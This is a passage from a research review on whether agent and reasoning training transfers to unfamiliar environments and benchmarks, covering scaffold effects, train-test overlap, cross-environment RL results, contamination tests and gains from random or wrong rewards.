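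Training on Hanabi improved the small model on hard logic problems unrelated to the game, although its skill at tracking the game did not carry over to a different scaffold. The researchers trained it on 10,000 exercises in working out what each player could know about the hidden cards. The share of the logic problems it solved at least once in eight attempts then rose from 15% to 37%, and further RL on Hanabi raised it to 61%.

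Coding agents show mixed results when the scaffold changes. MiniMax, an AI company, reports that one of its models did very well on tests but that its performance would "plummet" in a different scaffold. Its later model M2.5 scored 79.7% and 76.1% on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds that the company calls out-of-distribution. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) let a scaffold's tools evolve while a 9-billion-parameter model trained with them. Removing those tools afterwards lowered the score by up to 7.7 points.

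A new scaffold can also change an agent's token use more than its success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

### Three borderline cases

A new benchmark is still in domain if it uses the same tool servers as the training set. A tool server is a program that gives models access to a service, such as web search, through a shared protocol called MCP. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), one of the benchmarks used for Rufus-Air, has 1,000 tasks, split at random into a public and a private half. The private half would be an in-domain test for an agent trained on the public half, because the tasks would be new but the kinds of tools would be the same.

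A separately written benchmark can have the same problem. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), all the research tasks use one server for searching Google and another for reading web pages. A new set of research questions using those two servers might cover new subjects, but an agent trained on the original tasks would already have learned to use every tool.

Checks for overlap between training and test data can miss shared tools. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared wording and similar meaning. The comparison covers the text of the tasks, so training and test sets with identical tools could still pass.

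Developers could also compare tool descriptions. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) uses a similarity score to find near-duplicates in a collection of tools. The near-duplicate rate was 2.8% for real MCP servers and 16.7% for BFCL v4, a version of the tool-call benchmark that Yin and colleagues used. The same method could show how many test tools have a close match in the training set.

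ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are harder to classify. In both, the agent moves around, opens things and puts objects in containers. One ALFWorld task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer. One ScienceWorld task is to test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity, then put it in a blue box if it does and an orange box if it doesn't. The agent has a battery, wires and light bulbs, and needs to know how to build a circuit.

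The action format differs too. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, ALFWorld lists complete actions, such as "go to cabinet 1", and the agent picks one. ScienceWorld gives 23 command patterns, such as "connect OBJ to OBJ", and the agent must fill in the objects. ScienceWorld also has a different subject and harder tasks, but its observations and interaction rules are similar to ALFWorld's. This similarity does not guarantee transfer, since Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban preserved ScienceWorld performance better than training on ALFWorld did.

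Their ScienceWorld test was also only partly new to the model. The starting model could solve hardly any ScienceWorld tasks, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of demonstrations, about 83% of which came from experts in ScienceWorld. The later RL was in ALFWorld and did not include ScienceWorld.

A developer might fine-tune a model only on mathematics and then test it on software repair. If pre-training included a lot of code, the model has already encountered programming. Any improvement may have come from fine-tuning making that existing knowledge easier to use, rather than from mathematics teaching the model to program. It would therefore be accurate to describe the test as "held out of post-training", but not as "unseen".

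Earlier training can also affect what a model forgets. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, during later RL, performance fell less in environments that the first round of fine-tuning had covered than in the one it had left out. Even for an open model, developers may not remove benchmark overlap equally from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) focused its removal on mid-training.

### A checklist for stating the distance

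Some researchers already describe how their training and test tasks differ. *TransHarness* (2026), which uses past tasks to improve a coding agent's scaffold, compares its development tasks with its test benchmarks by code repository, task type and application domain. For agents in general, a report should state which training it refers to and cover each of the seven dimensions. The table applies this checklist to two of the experiments above.

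| What to state | Text-only mathematics, tested on τ²-bench retail | RL in ALFWorld, tested on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Which training counts | Mathematics post-training only | RL only; earlier SFT included ScienceWorld |
| Task instances | New | New |
| Difficulty | Several dependent steps instead of one answer | Harder, with experiments in several stages |
| Subject matter | Shop orders | Laboratory science |
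| Tools or action format | 13 new tools | Command patterns instead of complete actions |
| Observations | Database records and customer messages | Similar room descriptions, but longer |
| Interaction rules | Must follow a policy and ask the customer | Similar; the agent still acts alone |
| Scaffold | New tool-calling loop | Similar prompt and response format |

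## How agents trained in one environment perform in others

An agent trained in one environment has practised taking actions, unlike a model trained on mathematics in text. Testing it in a different environment shows whether this practice still helps when the tools, observations and rules change. Published results range from losses in every unfamiliar environment to gains on five outside benchmarks at once.

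### Five environments, one at a time

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a single environment, then tested each trained model in all five environments. These were WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, plus SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, and TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task. The table shows the change in score from the starting model, in points.

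| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environments where it was trained but only 3.3 in others, and the 7B model gained 41 and 3.4. Gains transferred much better between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

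How much training in one environment improves scores in others depends heavily on the test environment. Scores rose in all 16 held-out tests on TextCraft and BabyAI, but in only 12 of the 24 on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues suggest that agents need less background knowledge for TextCraft and BabyAI. ALFWorld and SearchQA also give an agent little help after a mistake.

Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the largest held-out gain. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to write better search queries. In one example, the starting model pasted the customer's whole request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details.

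The largest loss came from training in BabyAI, which lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, although its scores in the other three environments rose by 1.8 points on average. Dependence on BabyAI's list of valid actions, the cause Xi and colleagues give, can't fully explain the loss, because the 3B model saw the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Two other studies found similarly uneven transfer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in each of six social environments and found the clearest transfer between those with similar interaction structures. A model that became very good at a marketplace task gained almost nothing on average in the other five environments. *Gym-V* (2026), which trains agents that work from images, attributes its worst losses to a "default strategy" that works in the training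 environment but is wrong in the new one. The same problem explains why the ALFWorld-trained agent failed at customer service, where it called tools without waiting for the customer's answer.

### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues then trained the 7B model in two environments in turn, covering all 20 ordered pairs. In 13 of these runs, the score in the first environment changed by less than 1.5 points during training in the second. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

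The paper also concludes that a model trained in one environment and then another generally scores at least as well in the second as a model trained only there. Its detailed results support this in only five of the 20 runs. Most of the others came within five points, but a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained only in BabyAI.

Training in two environments can lower an agent's score in a third even when training in either one alone raises it, so measuring each environment's effect separately is not enough to predict their combined effect. Training only in ALFWorld raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training only in WebShop raised it to 79.2. Training in WebShop and then ALFWorld gave 76.3, but the opposite order gave 49.7, well below the starting model's score.

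Xi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of all five environments and others on all five in sequence. Their graphs show similar final scores for the two approaches. This is evidence that one model can learn all five, but the experiments had no held-out environment for testing transfer.

Training an agent on a mix of environments can also lead to worse performance than training separately in each one. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), mixing lowered performance by 1.3% when the agent received text observations and by 10.7% when it received images.

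### Information in the state and difficulty of planning

Liu and colleagues studied what makes training in one environment improve performance in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After an SFT warm-up, they ran 150 steps of RL in one environment, with three random seeds. The table shows success rates averaged over the last four checkpoints.

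| RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every held-out score fell. Training on Sokoban lowered the ScienceWorld score less than training on ALFWorld did, to 13.0% rather than 10.0%.

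Liu and colleagues propose two properties to explain which environments do less damage. State information richness is the amount of information the agent must process at each step, which they measure as the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long plan. They measure it as the average length of 128 attempts by the warmed-up model, counting every failure as 50 steps. If s is the share of successful attempts and L their average length, planning complexity is

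s·L + 50·(1 − s)

They also ranked the trained models in each held-out environment and added up the ranks, so a lower total means that training preserved more.

| Environment | Characters per state | Planning complexity | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

On this account, training on Sokoban harms performance in other environments less than training on ALFWorld does, because Sokoban's states contain twice as much text and its puzzles require harder planning. Keeping track of the walls, the box and the target might be useful practice for a simulated laboratory, even though ALFWorld's household looks more like a laboratory than Sokoban's puzzles do.

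However, the measure of planning complexity depends mostly on how often the model fails. If the success rates in the 128 attempts matched those of the warmed-up model in the first table, a successful attempt took about 13 steps in ALFWorld and only 7 in Sokoban. Sokoban would then score higher because the model failed there more often, even though its successful attempts were shorter.

Four environments are also too few to establish a correlation. A random ranking of them would match the sum of ranks at least as closely as planning complexity does about one time in five, and at least as closely as state information richness does about three times in eight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their first analysis was "relatively ad hoc" and call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

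A rival explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more in its training environment. ALFWorld training raised the model's ALFWorld score by 61 points, while Sokoban training raised its Sokoban score by only 36. To test this explanation, the researchers continued the Sokoban training to 300 steps, which increased the gain to 68 points. The Sokoban-trained model still scored higher on WebShop, at 36.9%, than the ALFWorld-trained model. But its ScienceWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% after ALFWorld training. So Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld as preparation for ScienceWorld, the best-known comparison in the study, disappears once both models have learned a similar amount.

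### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues also changed state information richness directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw in half of the training attempts. An ALFWorld room might have a blue wall, or a monitor displaying a WebShop page. The goal, actions and reward stayed the same.

Compared with ordinary training, the technique raised 11 of 15 held-out scores, lowered three and left one unchanged. The largest gain was on WebShop, where the model trained in Sokoban without the SFT warm-up scored 24.8% instead of 15.0%, still well below its starting score of 34.4%. Only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting level, so the technique mostly limits declines in performance.

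The experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed one thing in the same environment. But irrelevant text trains an agent to ignore distractions, while a long Sokoban state contains details that matter, so the experiment supports adding distractions to training more clearly than it supports choosing environments with longer states.

### Warm-up and step-by-step thinking

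The SFT warm-up, which included examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld but not Sokoban, also reduced the drop in the WebShop score after training in Sokoban. The score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it.

Training in WebShop lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% after the warm-up, but barely changed it without the warm-up (12.5% to 12.8%). Sokoban is the only environment the warm-up left out, so other environments might not show the same drop.

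Letting the model reason before each action usually helped in unfamiliar environments. After ALFWorld training, the warmed-up model scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. The model without the warm-up did not need reasoning in ALFWorld itself, perhaps because it could rely on patterns specific to that environment. It scored 73.0% there with reasoning and 77.0% without it.

The researchers switched reasoning off in both training and testing but don't report how the starting models performed without it. The poor WebShop score may therefore come partly from testing without reasoning. There were also exceptions, such as models trained in WebShop, which did better on Sokoban without reasoning.

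### Office tasks and software repair

An experiment at Surge AI, a company that builds environments for training agents, produced much broader gains. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None of the tasks were in software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, or each benchmark's own overall score.

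| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, a second paper on the same experiment, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) try to explain the gain on SWE-Bench Pro. They argue that the model became better at setting local goals, keeping track of relevant information, remembering the main goal and checking its work.

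One office task was to create a library catalogue from a workbook. The starting model extracted 44 books, read back its own file and reported that the catalogue was complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors before continuing. In a software task, the starting model changed a component and removed functions that other code still called. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a check.

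Measurements over 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks show changes in the same direction:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to look up information, per run | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved information that repeats earlier results | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines added in the final change | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Runs with a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs with an edit after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

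These figures show that the model worked differently, but not that each change helped. A small edit can be wrong, and an agent can run a test and ignore the result. The case studies also leave out the tasks on which the model got worse. Ritchie and colleagues examined all 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterwards. The net gain was only about 42 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that it had solved before.

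### How training could have produced the Surge AI gains

The researchers designed part of the reward to keep the agent working. Let r be the share of a task's criteria that the agent satisfied and n its number of tool calls. When r was below 0.5, the agent received the larger of r and

e = 0.05·min(n, 6) + 0.05·F + 0.05·D

where F is 1 if the agent finished normally and D is 1 if it used several different tools. An agent that met 20% of the criteria could therefore receive 0.40 instead of 0.20 by making six calls, using several tools and finishing normally.

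This effort reward could explain some gains on tasks that the starting model rarely completed. In an earlier evaluation, scores on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%. The reward is a less convincing explanation for the SWE-Bench Pro results, because the starting model already made far more than six calls there. Mehta and colleagues did not train a model without the effort reward, and the second paper does not mention it.

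Before RL, the model also learned from 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It may have picked up Kimi's habits of checking and testing then, and the experiment does not separate the effects of SFT and RL.

Toolathlon was not fully independent of the training either. It inspired the office tasks, which reused some of its tool servers and tool descriptions. Its scores also influenced the choice of starting model and teacher. No Toolathlon tasks or graders were in the training data. The software benchmarks are less closely related to the training, but the first paper lists terminals and the command language Bash among the training tools, so the model had practised with some of the tools that software repair requires.

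Continuing RL for a second and third pass through the tasks eventually made the model worse. All the results come from one full training run, and all the authors work for a company with a commercial interest in the value of such environments. The evidence would be much stronger if another group repeated the experiment and included SFT alone as a comparison.

### CoreCraft and Agent World Model

Surge AI had already reported similar results from a single environment. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks from a simulated customer-support department at a computer-parts shop. The model's score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on τ²-bench retail, which is fairly similar to the training tasks, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, averaged over three evaluations. They attribute the gains to the environment's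 quality, diversity and realism, but did not test versions without these features.

Agent World Model takes the opposite approach, using many environments written by a language model. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in 526 of these environments, each with its own database and tools (*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

| Model size | BFCL-V3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
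|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but the gains were largest on simple tasks. The 8B model gained 26.7 points on BFCL-V3 tasks that needed few tool calls and 1.1 points on the hardest ones. This suggests that the model learned more about using tools correctly than about carrying out long plans.

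### Why some studies find losses and others broad gains

The studies disagree partly because each compares its model's gains on unfamiliar tasks with its gains on familiar ones, and the gains on familiar tasks differ widely. The office-trained model gained an average of 5.4 points on the five outside benchmarks, not far above the 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues' 7B models gained in unfamiliar environments. But Xi and colleagues' models gained 41 points in their training environments, which makes their transfer look weak, whereas the office-trained model gained only 17.5 points on its own kind of task. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the two results are less contradictory than they first appear.

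Liu and colleagues found a loss where Xi and colleagues found a gain, although both trained a model in ALFWorld and tested it on WebShop. Xi and colleagues' 7B model improved from 28.6 to 34.3, while Liu and colleagues' model without the warm-up fell from 34.4 to 15.2. A weak starting policy may explain the drop. Llama could hardly complete any WebShop tasks until Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of RL there, and training elsewhere then removed much of this new skill. The two studies also score WebShop differently and use different model families.

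A weak starting policy can also make gains look broader than they are, because fixing a single fault, such as invalid tool calls, can raise many scores at once. This is more likely when tests share an interface. In Agent World Model, every test used the same two general commands, one to list the available tools and one to call them, whereas Xi and colleagues' environments each had their own commands. A model trained on *EnvScaler* (2026), another set of synthetic environments, fell from 53.8 to 36.8 on BFCL-V3 when Wang and colleagues tested it through their interface, yet it beat their own 8B model on τ²-bench. An unfamiliar interface may explain part of the drop.

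Training can transfer between tasks of the same kind even when the facts involved are entirely different. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents practised searching for facts about fictional worlds and then improved on questions about the real one. The gains tend to shrink as the new tasks become less like the training tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.63 on new optimisation problems, but 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of tasks that changed the structure of the decision or limited what the agent could find out.

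Variety in training has the most direct experimental support. The performance of Wang and colleagues' 4B model fell sharply when they trained it in only 10 environments, but improved substantially with 100 and further with 526. *Agent-World* (2026) found that increasing the number of environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average of four test scores from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after 500. *DIVE* (2026) separated variety from quantity and found that adding a wider range of tools and tasks improved out-of-domain results more than adding up to four times as much data of one kind.

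No fixed number of environments guarantees transfer. *EnvScaler* used SFT and found its largest improvement between zero and 20 environments, whereas RL on Agent World Model's 10 environments hurt performance. CoreCraft is a single environment, but its 1,000 tasks vary widely. The variety of tasks may therefore matter more than the number of environments.

Transfer also depends on the training objective. *State2State* (2026) found that ordinary RL on ScienceWorld tasks transferred little to ALFWorld. Training for the same number of steps with a different objective, based on states found by exploring ScienceWorld, transferred better.

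The evidence that model size matters is weaker. Surge AI's models are far larger than the others, but they were also trained differently. In comparisons that varied only size, Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models had almost the same average held-out gain, and Agent World Model's 14B model gained less on τ²-bench than its two smaller models. Very small models may still have a disadvantage. In *CrossEnv* (2026), which tested agents on workflows longer than those in training, the 4B and 8B models kept improving through the later training stages, while the 1.7B model got worse.

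## Prior exposure as a rival explanation of a gain

Surge AI's model, which was trained on office tasks, may have improved at software repair because that training taught it good habits, or because it brought out what the model already knew about code. The second explanation depends on exposure, meaning any earlier contact, at any stage of training, with a test's tasks, answers, tools or subject matter. Contamination is the narrower case in which the training data contained the test items or their answers.

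### Four things a model may bring to a test

Suppose a model fails Hernandez's request about the air purifier, and succeeds after training on something unrelated. What it brought from earlier training could explain the change in four ways:

- Memorised items: the model has seen this very task, including the correct final state of the database, and now recalls it.
- Familiar task type: it has practised on other customer-service conversations, in which an agent verifies an identity, looks up an order and asks for confirmation.
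- Familiar subject or tools: it has read about refunds, or used similar order look-ups, but never in such a conversation.
- Ability already present: it could already handle the request in some attempts, and training made it succeed more often, for example by breaking a habit of calling tools too early.

These can occur together, since an ability has to come from some earlier training. They differ in what they predict:

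| Explanation | Fresh test items | Other model families | Repeated attempts by the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | The gain disappears | Only families that saw the items gain | Often succeed on old items, rarely on fresh ones |
| Familiar task type | The gain remains until the format changes | Families with similar practice gain | Often succeed in the familiar format |
| Familiar subject or tools | The gain remains until the subject or tools change | Families that know the subject or tools gain | Succeed on parts of the task, sometimes on all of it |
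| Ability already present | The gain remains, even after weak or unrelated training | Families that already have the ability gain | Often include a success |

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that succeeds in 2 of 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. If training raises pass@1 to 70% and leaves pass@8 where it was, it has made existing successes more frequent. Repeated attempts can't separate ability from memory, though, because a model that memorised an answer will also produce it sooner or later.

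### Completing a problem from its first words

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests whether a model has memorised a problem by giving it only the first part and asking it to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of a MATH-500 problem about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and correctly answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question.

The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of it, in percent.

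| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, it answered 2.0% correctly. A general ability to guess how problems end would have worked on the new problems too, so the difference is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

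The test needs a baseline because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Llama completed the text exactly for three of the 30 problems (10.0%) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for five (16.7%).

Newer Qwen models show the same pattern. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 80% of each problem. The model produced the correct answer for 58.2% of MATH-500 problems and for none of the AIME 2025 problems. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it completed the text no more often than a Llama model did. Huan and colleagues trained this model, so their MATH-500 results are hard to interpret. Their RL model's gain on AIME 2025 is better evidence of a real improvement.

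### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If a model has memorised answers to a test, training might raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced GRPO's usual reward with ones that carry little or no information about the correct answer. One was a coin flip. Another rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label chosen from the model's own frequent answers. A third rewarded any answer in the requested box.

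Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained 29.1 points from correct rewards, 24.1 from wrong ones, 21.4 from random ones and 13.8 from the format reward. Two models from other families, OLMo2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, gained 15.5 and about 7 points from correct rewards but did not benefit from random or wrong ones.

The gains also varied with the date of the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from either random or wrong ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the model's training data, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation of the older questions would explain this difference, although AIME 2025 may just suit the model less well.

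Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, that training brings out a way of working the model learned in pre-training. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no interpreter to run it. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, made up the correct output, "10.816653826391969", and answered 3√13. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 35.0% without. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 95% of its answers.

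To test whether code contributed to the improvement, the researchers made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, about half the gain from training with correct rewards. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, training with a format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with wrong rewards still did, so code can't be the whole explanation.

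The way the model uses code suggests that it is familiar with a type of task. It kept its accuracy when the researchers changed the numbers in common benchmark problems, so it could not have been relying on recalled answers alone. But it stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story. They suspect that pre-training included many mathematics problems solved with code.

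### How a coin flip can change a model

With random rewards, GRPO's advantages average zero, so its upward and downward updates to token probabilities should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.85 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, which favours what the model already tends to write. When the researchers disabled clipping, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains.

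*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same argument to support contamination as the explanation, since memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and identifies layers in which training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question would also meet that definition if the model had merely adopted a better strategy.

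Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful and mainly makes its outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. They note, however, that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains from random rewards. The mechanism is therefore unsettled, but a gain of 20 points on MATH-500 does not require an informative reward.

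### Fresh arithmetic

*Reasoning or Memorization?* includes a test, RandomCalculation, that no model can have memorised. A program generates arithmetic expressions of one to 20 steps from numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, with 1,000 problems of each length. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps, and separately on 700 with ten, and held out the other 300 of each length.

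Many answers have long decimals, so a reward that required an exact match would almost always be zero. With a for the model's answer, b for the correct one and ε for a tiny constant, the researchers instead used

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

An answer of 8,587 to a problem whose answer is 8,586 earns about 0.5.

Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The model trained on them outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, so training did more than make existing successes more frequent. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at five steps, which faded at ten. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, made performance collapse.

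The researchers conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the experiment can't rule out strong mathematical ability. Ten-step arithmetic is new to Qwen, but Qwen also does it badly, since its accuracy falls as expressions get longer. Separating the two explanations requires a task that the model has never seen and can already do well.

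### Strong ability without contamination

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for such a task. They measured ability with pass@k and contamination with the truncated-problem test, then sorted combinations of model and task into three groups:

- Contaminated and strong: Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.
- Clean and weak: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, and both models on most logic puzzles, including a collection called SynLogic.
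- Clean and strong: both models on Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

Neither model could complete any truncated Operation problem. For the logic tests, the researchers trained on SynLogic puzzles, so the Operation scores also measure performance outside the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent after training with each reward, and after training with correct rewards on one selected problem.

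| Model and test | Group | Start | Correct | Random | Wrong | One problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Contaminated, strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | Clean, strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama, Operation | Clean, strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | Clean, weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Clean, weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
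| Llama, SynLogic | Clean, weak | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Correct rewards helped in every row. Random rewards, wrong rewards and training on a single problem helped where the model was already strong, whether or not the test was contaminated, and mostly failed where it was weak. Two other methods produced much the same pattern. Training on the test questions with the model's most common answer as the label raised Qwen's Operation score by 28.4 points and its SynLogic score by 0.3. Learning only from failed attempts brought Qwen to 68.7% on MATH-500, almost as high as full training, but left its SynLogic score at 1.5%.

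These effects can occur without contamination, and using a fresh test doesn't remove them. Training Qwen on SynLogic puzzles with random rewards raised its score by 26.4 points on a different kind of problem. A researcher who saw only that gain might conclude that the logic puzzles had taught the model to reason.

The division between strong and weak combinations is less clear than their labels imply. Before training, Qwen scored 46.0% on Operation and Llama scored 46.3% on MATH-500, based on the most common of 16 answers, yet the researchers call the first combination strong and the second weak. There are also exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, and training Llama on its own most common answers raised its MATH-500 score by the same amount.

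Some of the apparent ability may also reflect how well the model handles the prompt and answer format. Rewarding only the correct format took Llama to 68.8% on Operation, about as high as random rewards did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports something similar for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before RL, the model's score on MATH-500 drops sharply when the prompt uses the official chat template, and much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template.

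### When any training raises the score

If a model already has an ability, training on almost anything might bring it out. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every copy in all four domains. One domain is logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and another is puzzles of 36 types. The table shows how many points each score changed between the first and last training step.

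| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

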